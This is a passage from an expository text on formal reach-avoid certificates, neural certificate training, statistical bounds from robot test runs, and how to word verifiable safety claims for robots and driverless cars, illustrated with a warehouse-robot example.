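| 2 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.283 |

The average is always at least 0.05 below the current value, so all four conditions hold and the robot docks with probability at least 1 − 1/250 = 0.996. The true probability is about 0.9967. The same score works with β = 300, but no score works with β = 301, because the bound would exceed the true probability.

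The guarantee sets no deadline, but ε gives a rough one. A run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, which is 20 here, so the chance that it is still going after J steps is at most 20/J. The robot therefore docks within 2,000 steps with probability at least 0.986. Its true chance of docking within just 10 steps is higher than that.

### Training a network to find the certificate

Guessing a certificate for three positions in a corridor is much easier than finding one for a machine whose position and speed vary continuously and whose controller is a neural network. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022, presented at AAAI 2023) introduced the certificate described above and a way to train a second network to serve as one. Theirs was the first method to give such guarantees without a time limit for general nonlinear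 systems with noise.

Their program alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a first version of the policy, with a reward of 1 in the goal region and −1 in the unsafe region.
2. The learner adjusts the policy and the certificate together. At a set of sample states, it penalizes every violation of the conditions.
3. The verifier covers the state space with a grid and searches for places where a condition might fail.
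4. If it finds any, the learner adds those states to its training set, the verifier makes its grid finer, and the cycle repeats.
5. If it finds none, the program reports the proved probability. If time runs out first, it reports "unknown".

The verifier has to draw a conclusion about infinitely many states from finitely many grid points. It does this by requiring a safety margin at each point. Suppose that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and let L_V, L_f and L_π limit how fast the certificate, the dynamics and the policy can change from one state to another. Moving by τ changes V by at most L_V τ. It also changes the action, and through it the next state, so the average of V at the next step changes by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The verifier therefore requires V to fall on average by more than

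τ × L_V × (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

at each grid point, which guarantees that it also falls everywhere in between.

This margin requires a fine grid. If L_V is 10, the other two limits are 1, and V falls by 0.03 on average, then τ has to be below 0.001. A square two units wide then needs about 4 million grid points, and a cube of the same width needs about 27 billion. Žikelić and colleagues also penalize networks whose outputs change quickly, because a smoother network allows a coarser grid.

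Errors in training can make a certificate fail the verifier's check, but they can't make the proof wrong. The learner estimates the average of V from random samples, whereas the verifier computes an upper limit on that average by dividing the possible disturbances into intervals and taking the largest value of V in each.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks, with a three-hour limit for each. For comparison, they trained a ranking supermartingale while ignoring the unsafe region, then calculated the reach-avoid probability it guaranteed.

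| Task | Highest probability proved | Proved when safety came second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | None |

These numbers are the lower bounds the program proved, so the policies may succeed more often. A second experiment started from policies with only a fifth as much initial training. When the program could change only the certificate, it failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system, more than in the main experiment, and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. So the certificate is also useful for training the policy, but only if the initial policy is reasonably good.

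### Other conditions and other searches

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compared this certificate with several alternatives. They point out that the original theorem assumes the system can never leave the region where V is defined. For many systems, only the whole state space meets this assumption, because a large enough push can carry them out of any smaller region. The remedy is to require a score of at least β everywhere outside the region, which in effect treats everything there as unsafe.

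An older approach uses two scores, one to prove that the system stays safe forever and another to prove that it reaches its goal. Gaussian noise eventually pushes a robot out of any bounded area, so the first score can't be used to prove anything, even if the robot nearly always reaches its goal long before then. A reach-avoid guarantee doesn't have this problem because it covers only the risk before the robot arrives.

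Another alternative uses a score h that is at most 1 in the goal region and at most 0 in the unsafe region. Everywhere else it must satisfy

h(s) ≤ λ × (average of h at the next state),

where λ is slightly below 1. The reach-avoid probability is then at least h(s₀). For a single starting state, some choice of h and λ can prove any probability below the true one, so this condition loses almost nothing in principle. Whether that remains so for a whole range of starting states is an open question.

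Cao and colleagues also compared two ways of searching for a certificate. If the dynamics are polynomial, the certificate can be a polynomial too, and for some conditions the search becomes a standard optimization problem that doesn't require repeated guessing and checking. The table shows the highest probability they tried for each of their four two-dimensional systems. The times are for the conditions that worked.

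| System | Polynomial certificate | Neural certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy polynomial system | 0.65 in 18 seconds | None found |
| Predator-prey model | 0.90 in 5–6 seconds | None found |
| Linear system from Žikelić and colleagues | 0.80 in under a second | 0.80 in 14–65 seconds |
| System with a sine term | Not applicable | 0.60 in 47–183 seconds |

Cao and colleagues allowed the neural method only ten rounds and used very small networks, so more rounds or larger networks might have fixed some of the failures. But nothing guarantees that the cycle ever ends, and they report that new counterexamples don't always improve the certificate. For a small polynomial system, a polynomial certificate is probably the better one to try first.

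### From two dimensions to five

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous time, where noise is Brownian motion. Its certificate gives the same bound, 1 − 1/β, but requires the score to have a negative average rate of change instead of a fixed decrease per step.

They combine the learner and the verifier in one program, which divides the state space into cells, computes the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell, and trains the network to reduce the sum of these violations. When the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the proof is complete. To save memory, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighboring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

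In every row below, the program proved a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.95. The first four rows are versions of geometric Brownian motion, a standard test system in which the noise grows with the state. In the last three rows, the program also trained the controller.

| System | Dimensions | Cells | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
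| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The best earlier method for such systems ran out of memory at three dimensions. In the aircraft result, the closest of these to real engineering, the controller takes a simulated NASA aircraft from near-hover into forward flight despite random disturbances. But the model covers only motion in the vertical plane, so the proof doesn't cover a roll or a sideways gust. A robot arm with six joints has twelve dimensions if the state includes each joint's angle and speed, which is well beyond what this method can handle.

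For larger systems, Kong and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. Their program fits the last layer of the certificate to a million random states, which took 94 seconds for a ten-dimensional system. The resulting β corresponds to a probability of 0.999994. This figure applies only if the certificate's conditions hold everywhere, but the program checked them only at the sampled states. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, they hold everywhere except in a region that contains at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution. In a warehouse of 10,000 square meters, such a region could cover 1.3 square meters, which could include a slippery patch of floor at the top of the stairs.

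### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which predicts the discounted reward the policy will collect from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the right reward, the value function can also serve as a certificate. For a robot that stays at its dock, the reward is 1 for each step at the dock and 0 elsewhere. The certificate is the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the value of the current state, where γ is the discount factor.

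In the noisy warehouse without a stairwell, with γ = 0.9, the values at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 8.90, 7.92 and 7.05. The certificate's values are therefore 0, 1.10, 2.08 and 2.95, and its value falls by at least 0.78 on average with each attempt. An engineer who has trained the policy and computed its values exactly can prove arrival with no extra work.

This result concerns reaching the goal with probability one, so it doesn't help in the stairwell example. It also assumes that the policy does reach the goal with probability one and that its average arrival time has an upper limit. Abate and colleagues tested it on a finite grid, where they could solve for the values exactly and compare the results with PRISM's. For a larger system, a neural network would only approximate the values, so someone would still have to check the conditions.

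### Learning to meet a required probability

An operator usually wants the robot to save energy or time as well as reach its goal. Pan, Wu and colleagues (*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, ICML 2026) train a policy to minimize cost while keeping its reach-avoid probability above a chosen level p. They prove one of their bounds, but training relies on an estimate.

The theorem concerns a discounted score similar to Cao and colleagues' h. A run that succeeds after T steps adds at most γ^T, which is less than 1, to this score, and a run that fails adds nothing. The score therefore never exceeds the reach-avoid probability, but it can be far below it. If γ = 0.99 and a robot always succeeds after exactly 100 steps, the theorem's lower bound on this probability is at most 0.37. If the robot takes 500 steps, the bound is below 0.01.

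To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide the score by the average of γ^T over successful runs. They say the result is not a certified bound. It would be one if the score and the average were exact, because the score never exceeds the true probability multiplied by that average, but neural networks estimate both. If a network estimates the average as 0.30 when it is actually 0.37, a success rate of 80% can look like 99%. Even the undivided score is a proved bound only when its equation is solved exactly, which training doesn't do.

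There is also a proof that learning converges with probability one to a policy that is locally optimal for the estimated objective. This doesn't establish that the policy meets the required probability.

With p set to 0.5 and random noise in the actions, the policy reached its goal safely in 94% of runs with a simulated hopping robot and 80% with a simulated running robot. For the hopping robot, values of p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 or more raised the cost sharply for little gain. In these experiments, p served more to adjust the balance between success and cost than to guarantee a probability of success. An engineer could train a policy this way and then try to find a certificate for it separately.

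### Borrowing a guarantee from a fallback

Engineers can also combine a learned policy with a simpler controller they already trust. In *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) keep a fallback policy available while an agent learns. In *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to an already trained policy.

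Switching freely between two policies can make both fail, since each may undo the other's progress. In the 2025 design, the learned policy therefore acts only when the estimated value of the current state exceeds the best value so far by at least a fixed amount ν. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the learned policy still acts with a small probability that shrinks over time.

The estimated value has an upper limit, so there can be only finitely many new records. If it ranges from 0 to 100 and ν is 0.1, there can be at most 1,000. The number of extra turns is also finite with probability one, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After some point, the fallback therefore stays in control permanently. Bolychev and colleagues conclude that if the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the allowed chance of failure, so does the combination. Reaching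 the goal means that the distance to it shrinks toward zero.

The fallback must have at least a 95% chance of success from every possible state, including any state where the learned policy might leave the robot. A fallback that meets this requirement succeeds with probability one. The proof uses Lévy's zero-one law, a standard result in probability. It implies that on a run that fails, the chance of eventual success, updated at every step, must shrink toward zero. But with this fallback the updated chance never drops below 0.95, so failing runs have probability zero.

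A fallback with a real chance of falling down the stairs doesn't qualify, because it has no chance of success from the bottom. If the requirement is relaxed to cover only states upstairs, the risks can add up. Suppose the fallback has a 5% chance of falling each time it passes the stairwell. After each safe pass, a badly trained value estimate returns control to the learned policy, which takes the robot back to the start. The robot then has a 40% chance of falling within ten passes, although the fallback alone would have failed only 5% of the time.

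Osinenko and colleagues say that a suitable fallback is usually easy to find with classical control methods, which is reasonable for a pendulum or a wheeled robot on open ground. They also suggest estimating the fallback's success rate from test runs. But test runs from randomly chosen starting states measure the average success rate, and the theorem needs the rate from the worst starting state. In their six simulated tasks, the agent with a fallback learned faster than standard agents and ended up performing at least as well.

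The guarantee covers only whether the robot reaches the goal. A stronger version also limits how far the robot strays from the goal, but it requires the fallback to approach the goal at a known rate. The robot can also take a long time to arrive if the probability of the learned policy's extra turns falls slowly. If that probability starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% per step, the policy may take about 1,000 extra turns on average.

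### How far such proofs can carry a safety claim

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from pendulums to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety case have three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. A reach-avoid certificate is a small working example. The dynamics and the noise are the world model, the goal and unsafe regions are the specification, and 1 − 1/β is the guarantee.

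The best argument for this program is that a proof covers every state in the model, including states nobody thought to test, and that a skeptic can check it without trusting whoever trained the AI. Testing also depends on a model, usually an unstated one, because a tester has to assume that future conditions will resemble those of the test. Someone writing a proof at least has to state the assumptions, so others can challenge them.

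Critics reply that the danger lies in the assumptions. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof about a model does not guarantee the same result in the physical world, and that the most serious threats involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model accurately enough. If a model leaves out the stairwell, a more powerful verifier will produce the same false assurance in less time.

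The certificate still holds in the real world if the model is accurate enough. If e is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any state, capping the score at β limits the effect of the error to eβ, so the certificate holds when e is below ε/β. For the robot beside the stairwell, ε is 0.05 and β is 250, so the model must misplace less than 1 in 5,000. Some limit on model error is unavoidable, because if the model omits a chance e of entering an unsafe state on the first step, the robot fails with probability at least e, regardless of the proof. An engineer claiming a failure rate of one in a million therefore has to rule out model errors of that size.

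Recent work has strengthened the proofs faster than it has made the models more trustworthy. Between 2022 and 2026, neural certificates progressed from small demonstrations to systems with five dimensions and a simplified aircraft. Mallik and Žikelić's certificates for parametric models, also from 2026, partly address doubts about the models by covering a whole range of values for an unknown quantity. But *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), an overview of the field, describes a checking step that uses full knowledge of the model, while noting that engineers often know real systems only in part and that AI components are often black boxes, known only by their inputs and outputs.

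Both sides are right about different systems. In a fenced warehouse with a barrier at the stairs, an engineer can list what might happen and measure how often wheels slip, so a proof adds a good deal to what tests alone could show. On a public street, or for an AI that persuades people or designs molecules, nobody can yet put a credible upper limit on e, and a proven probability of 99.9999% would mostly reflect how confident the model's writer was.

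## What test runs can and cannot show

When nobody can put a credible limit on a model's error, engineers can still run the real robot and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds s times in n runs, s/n estimates its probability of success by the test's deadline, under the test's conditions. The usual calculations assume that every run has the same probability of success, that no run affects another, and that the tester chose the number of runs in advance.

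### Why a perfect record leaves room for failure

A robot that fails one time in ten still has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so 20 successes in 20 runs can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. In general, if the robot fails with probability f, its chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that gives such a record at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

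Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will state a false one in at most about 5% of tests. The bound never reaches zero because no finite number of runs can rule out a rare failure, just as a learner can't tell a locked door from one that rarely opens.

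To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to about 47,000. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, mentions an automated test station that completed about 850 runs of a small robot arm in 24 hours. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take five weeks.

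### Exact and Wilson intervals

Most test records include some failures, so testers usually give a range of plausible success rates. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. In the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, the lower end is the success rate at which a result this good or better would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have the same chance. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower end solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%. The one-sided 95% lower bound for the same record is 86.1%, so a report should state which kind it uses.

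The Wilson interval is easier to calculate. It contains every rate p that is close enough to the observed rate p̂ to satisfy

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If all n runs succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is n/(n + 3.84). A common shortcut replaces the true success rate p with the observed rate p̂ under the square root in the standard error. For a perfect record, this gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that 20 successes in 20 runs prove the robot never fails.

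| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 10 | 44.4–97.5% | 49.0–94.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2–100% | 72.2–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2–100% | 83.9–100% |
| 61 of 100 | 50.7–70.6% | 51.2–70.0% |
| 250 of 250 | 98.5–100% | 98.5–100% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% |

The exact method captures the true rate in at least 95% of experiments. The Wilson method does so in about 95%, sometimes slightly fewer.

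### What published success rates support

A success rate means little unless the tester defines success. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, ask evaluators to state the completion criteria, the time limit, and how they count retries, aborted runs and human help. They point out that 90% success with retries differs from 90% on the first attempt. A robot that gets three independent attempts needs to succeed only 54% of the time on each to reach 90% overall.

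*Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (Fatemi, Liang and Fioretto, 2026) tests a planner that finds paths for up to 18 simulated robots at once on four kinds of map. A run succeeds if the planner finds collision-free paths within 900 seconds. On two kinds of map it succeeded every time, and the paper gives a Wilson lower bound of 98.5% for the success rate, which implies about 250 runs per setting. The tests assume the robots follow their paths perfectly, so the result doesn't cover errors in following them.

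The paper's main comparison shows 100% success in 11 of 12 settings, but its table of intervals shows 98% or 99% for three of those 11. A small test can easily miss failures this rare. The benchmark has 25 test problems per setting, and a planner with a 98% success rate has a 60% chance of solving all 25.

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen examined, 89 reported a real-robot experiment, and 19 of those didn't give the number of runs. Among the 39 that gave a number per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. A robot that succeeds in all ten runs might still have a true failure rate of 30%.

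Some percentages include credit for partial progress, so they aren't success rates. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran each method ten times on each of six tasks with humanoid robots and awarded points for milestones within each task. Their method scored 66.7% at loading laundry into a washing machine. If each run was worth three points, as the published scores suggest, the method earned 20 of 30. That total could come from ten runs with two points each and no complete successes, or from six complete successes, one run with two points and three with none. The intervals in the table above don't apply to such a score.

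The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) let language models steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks, after some practice episodes. If a model succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, the 95% Wilson interval would be 51–70%, but only for its average success rate across the tasks. A model that always succeeded at six tasks and almost always failed at the other four would get about the same total as one that succeeded six times in ten at every task. The highest of several models' scores is also more likely than a typical score to include some good luck.

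Suppose a company reports that its robot packs car parts with 96% success. A factory manager would need to know the number of runs to interpret that figure. The Wilson interval is 80–99% for 25 runs and 95–97% for 1,000. If the true success rate were at the lower end of the interval, a line that packs 1,000 parts a day would have about 195 failures a day in the first case and 54 in the second.

Comparing two robots takes more data than most papers collect. Abuelsamen calculates that with 20 runs per method, a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate could easily be due to chance. Estimating one success rate to within 10 points takes 93 runs in the worst case, and 381 to within 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 70%, a tester needs about 93 runs per method. If the tester runs both methods from the same starting conditions,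 and the outcomes differ in 30% of these pairs, 57 pairs are enough.

Testers can also influence the results without meaning to. Abuelsamen recommends a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, in which someone writes down the success criteria before the test and a different person scores the runs. The tester alternates between the policies being compared in one session without knowing which is which.

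### What breaks the arithmetic

Runs that share a set-up carry less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose a robot grasps each of 20 objects five times and succeeds in all 100 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an exact lower bound of 96.4% on its success rate. But if the outcome depends entirely on the object, the four repeats with each object add no information, so the robot has passed only 20 independent tests and the bound falls to 83.2%.

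Most cases fall somewhere in between. If there are m runs per object, and ρ is the correlation between two runs with the same object, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 grasps are worth about 33. To estimate success on new objects to within 10 points, Abuelsamen recommends about 93 different objects.

The path planner's 98.5% bound may have the same weakness. Fatemi and colleagues note that their intervals don't separate variation between test problems from variation between random seeds. If the 250 runs were ten attempts at each of 25 problems, and success depended only on the problem, the lower bound would fall to about 87%.

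Stopping when the results look good also makes a bound too optimistic. Suppose a robot's true success rate is exactly 80%, and a tester checks the one-sided 95% lower bound after every run, stopping as soon as it exceeds 80%. This happens after 14 successes in 14 runs, 21 in 22, or 28 in 30. A single check after a number of runs chosen in advance would give a bound above the true rate at most 5% of the time. Checking after every run produces such a bound within 30 runs about 8.6% of the time, and eventually with probability one.

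When researchers calculate many intervals, some are likely to miss the true value by chance alone. Abuelsamen gives the example of 12 methods measured in seven ways, which produces 84 intervals. If these are independent 95% intervals, about four should miss.

No number of test runs can show how an agent will perform in conditions that the test left out. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated benchmark in which changes to the camera reduced one robot policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. More runs with the original camera would have narrowed the interval around 95.3% without revealing this weakness. If one in ten runs in actual use had such a change, the overall success rate would be about 87%. In another version of the benchmark, changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings reduced models' success rates from above 90% to zero.

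Even a small software update can also make old test runs irrelevant. Gu and colleagues tested a rival policy that refines each set of actions in several steps. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 30 should have improved the actions, but the policy's score on a box-carrying task fell from 70% to 30%. They suspect the drop was partly due to the robot responding more slowly. With only ten runs per version, chance may also have contributed.

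Fixing the cause of each failure makes a robot better, but it also means that the earlier runs tested a different version. Strictly, only runs since the last change count toward a bound for the current version. An engineer can argue that a particular update couldn't have affected the outcome, but the bound then depends on that argument as well as on the runs.

### Getting more from fewer runs

A sequential test lets the tester check after every run without raising the risk of a false result. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the success rate is at most 80%. The tester starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.1875 after each success and by 0.25 after each failure. If the true rate is 80%, the amount stays level on average, because

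0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.

If the true rate is below 80%, the amount falls on average. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the bounds for barrier functions and reach-avoid certificates, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can stop when the amount reaches $20 and conclude that the rate is above 80%. This takes 18 runs if they all succeed, compared with 14 for a test of fixed length. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time needs a little over 30 runs on average.

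Graded scores can save more trials because they distinguish a robot that almost finishes from one that never moves. In work by Snyder and colleagues that Abuelsamen cites, a sequential test on graded scores reduced the number of real-robot trials by about 45%. Establishing one difference between two policies took 18 trials with a graded score, compared with 80 when counting successes. But a graded score doesn't measure how often the robot completes the task, so a robot that stacks nine dishes and always drops the tenth could score 90% with a success rate of zero.

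Simulation can also replace some real runs. The correction method of Badithela and colleagues, which saved up to a quarter of the real trials, works only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If both kinds of score have the same variance, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that variance, where ρ is now the correlation between them, so ρ must be above 0.5.

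In one test with 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the average width of the confidence interval fell from 18.7 points to 16. In another test, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulated trials because the remaining uncertainty came from the paired trials. To raise the correlation between simulated and real scores, Badithela and colleagues ran the simulator from 20 positions close to each real starting position and averaged the scores.

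These savings help most when a team wants to estimate an average or choose between policies. Even if a 25% saving carried over to rare failures, the engineer who needed 30,000 runs would still need 22,500. The simulator would also have to reproduce those rare failures.

### Injuries and deaths on the road

Driverless cars produce far larger records than laboratory robots do. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published analyses covering more than 100 million miles, in which its cars had roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

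Over 100 million miles, chance is a minor concern. If comparable human drivers would have had 400 injury crashes over that distance and the driverless cars had 80, the reduction would be 80%. Assuming crashes occur independently, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 75–84%.

The human figure is harder to establish because it is an estimate for people driving in similar places and conditions. Police records miss some minor crashes, and city streets have different risks from highways. If the estimate were twice the true figure, the reduction would be 60% instead of 80%, and the advantage would disappear only if the estimate were five times the true figure. The analyses are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers would have had on the same mix of roads. They can't show that the same advantage would hold on a different mix,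 such as one with more freeway driving.

They also don't establish that the cars cause 80% fewer deaths. Most injury crashes aren't fatal, and a car could be very good at avoiding low-speed collisions but less good at avoiding fatal ones.

Fatal crashes are also much rarer than injury crashes, so measuring their rate takes many more miles. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. At the assumed injury rate, the same test for injury crashes would take only about 750,000 miles.

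Even a fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one fatal crash in those 300 million miles. If it had one, it would need about 470 million miles in total to support the same claim. Showing a reduction of at least 80% would take about 1.5 billion miles without a fatal crash.

Companies also update their software as the miles accumulate, which makes this even harder. If one version drives 20 million miles without a fatal crash before the next replaces it, that record alone can rule out only fatal crash rates above 15 per 100 million miles, or 15 times the assumed human rate.

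## How to word a claim about a robot or vehicle

The claim that a robot "reliably returns to its dock" is too vague to prove wrong. A useful claim has to be possible to disprove, so it must specify what counts as success and when, where and how often the robot will achieve it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, ties every claim to a particular system, set of tasks and environment. It rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad because they leave out conditions that directly affect risk.

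### What the claim should state

- The event. "Docks" could mean touching the dock or charging from it.
- The deadline, in steps or seconds, including the time for any retries.
- The probability of success by the deadline, with a confidence level if it comes from test runs.
- The operating conditions, such as the place, speed, load, floor surface and people nearby.
- The version of the software and hardware.
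- The assumptions, such as a limit on model error or on the size of disturbances. A claim of eventual arrival that rests on samples may also need p_min.
- How someone monitors each assumption.
- What the system does when an assumption fails.
- What the claim does not cover.

A robot's owner doesn't always control which version of a model the robot uses. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. If a robot sends its camera images to such a model, its owner can't promise that the robot will still be using the tested version next month. The claim then has to lapse when the model changes, and the owner needs a way to find out about the change.

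*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each monitored assumption, the signal, how often the system checks it, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 meters per second, checks for people twice a second and needs 1 meter to brake. It can travel 0.75 meters between checks, so its sensor needs a range of at least 1.75 meters. With a range of 1.5 meters, the robot could detect a person too late to stop.

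Some assumptions are nearly impossible to monitor. If an engineer assumes a p_min of 0.01, there is no warning of a rarer transition before it happens. The claim should include this limitation and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

The right response to a failed assumption also depends on the machine. A cart can usually stop where it is, but a robot that is balancing or supporting a person may cause harm by stopping.

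### Why reaching the goal is not safety

An and colleagues' guarantee assumes that no reward is negative, so the designer can't penalize harm. If the only route to the dock passes through a group of people, an agent that meets the guarantee's conditions will plan to take that route.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes counting four outcomes instead of two. Here are invented results for two robots, each with 100 trips:

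| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Docks without a violation | 90 | 92 |
| Docks, but breaks a safety rule on the way | 7 | 0 |
| Fails to dock, but safely | 2 | 8 |
| Fails to dock and creates an unacceptable risk | 1 | 0 |

Robot A has the higher success rate (97% against 92%), but Robot B has the higher "safe-success rate", which counts only the first row. That rate still treats all violations alike, so the survey also recommends reporting their severity and the worst outcome observed.

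A reach-avoid probability is closer to what a safety engineer wants. But it covers only the unsafe states that the designer listed, and only until the robot arrives, so it doesn't include the risk of a battery fire while the robot charges afterward.

The goal may also be wrong. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that take instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it, and a car that reliably does as it is told will hit them. In its analysis of the driving model SimLingo, reaching the specified destination and rejecting dangerous instructions are separate functions, so evidence that a car does the first doesn't support a claim that it does the second.

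### Rewriting one claim

Suppose the maker of the noisy-warehouse robot advertises:

> The robot always reaches the dock.

Moves fail one time in ten and could go on failing, so this is false if "always" means on every possible run. The maker tries again:

> The robot eventually reaches the dock with probability one.

The claim that the robot will eventually reach its dock is true in the model. It is also true in the warehouse if the model lists every possible transition and there are no traps. A reviewer would ask about the open stairwell, which could be a trap. A barrier across it would make the claim much more credible. The claim still sets no time limit, so a robot that took a week to dock would satisfy it.

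> The robot reaches the dock within 30 seconds with probability at least 99%.

If each attempted move takes three seconds, a 30-second limit allows ten attempts, and a customer can count late arrivals. The model predicts a success rate of 99.99996%, but that figure depends on the model being right. The maker has also run 300 test trips without a failure, which supports a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence if the trips are independent. 99% is the number to publish unless the maker is prepared to defend the model as well.

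The claim still applies to any floor, any load and all future software. A version that a reviewer could check might read:

> With software version 4.2 and a load of up to 20 kg, the robot has at least a 99% chance of staying in its marked lane, docking and starting to charge within 30 seconds of leaving bay 3 (95% confidence, 300 trips). This claim applies on the ground floor of Warehouse A when the floor is dry, the lane is clear and the stair barrier is closed. It assumes that at least seven in ten attempted moves work. The shift supervisor inspects the floor. The robot monitors the lane, the barrier and its own failed moves, and if it detects a problem, it stops and calls the supervisor. The claim does not cover other starting points, later software or the risk of injury.

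| Clause | Evidence | What a reviewer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Docks in time and in lane, at least 99% | Logs of 300 trips, a number the maker chose in advance | Recount the trips and repeat some |
| Load, floor and lane | A record of the conditions on each trip | Check whether any trips used a full 20 kg load |
| Version 4.2 | The software identifier in each log | Compare it with the installed version |
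| Seven in ten moves work | Counts of attempted and failed moves | Repeat the calculation below |
| Barrier closed | An inspection, and a switch that detects an open gate | Open the gate during a trip |
| Stops when it detects a problem | Tests with deliberate faults | Cover a sensor during a trip |

The seven in ten figure comes from the model. If 70% of moves work, the robot docks within ten attempts 99.8% of the time. At 60%, it does so 98.8% of the time, which is too low. The robot could therefore call the supervisor when more than 40 of its last 200 attempts have failed. A robot whose moves fail 10% of the time would almost never reach this limit, while one whose moves fail 30% of the time would exceed it in more than 99% of sets of 200 attempts.

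The operator should also monitor the success rate, in case trips fail for reasons the assumptions don't cover. For example, the operator could suspend the claim if at least 5 of 100 trips fail. With a true success rate of 99%, this would happen by chance in about 1 in 300 such batches. If the rate fell to 90%, the rule would catch the drop in the first 100 trips 98% of the time. If it fell only to 97%, which triples the failures, the rule would catch it just 18% of the time, so detecting small declines takes more trips.

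A reviewer should ask how the maker scheduled the 300 trips. If they took place over 30 shifts and success depended entirely on the shift, for example because of how the cleaners left the floor, the trips would count as only 30 independent tests, and the lower bound would be about 90%.

The claim leaves out injuries because 300 trips provide very little evidence about them. Having no injuries in those trips shows only that the rate is below about 1% per trip, which could still mean two injuries a day at 200 trips a day. The maker needs a separate claim about injuries with different evidence, such as a low top speed and a bumper that cuts the motors without involving the learned policy.

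### The claim in an assurance case

An assurance case puts these claims together. When the subject is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe its three parts: a claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the warehouse robot, an outline might be:

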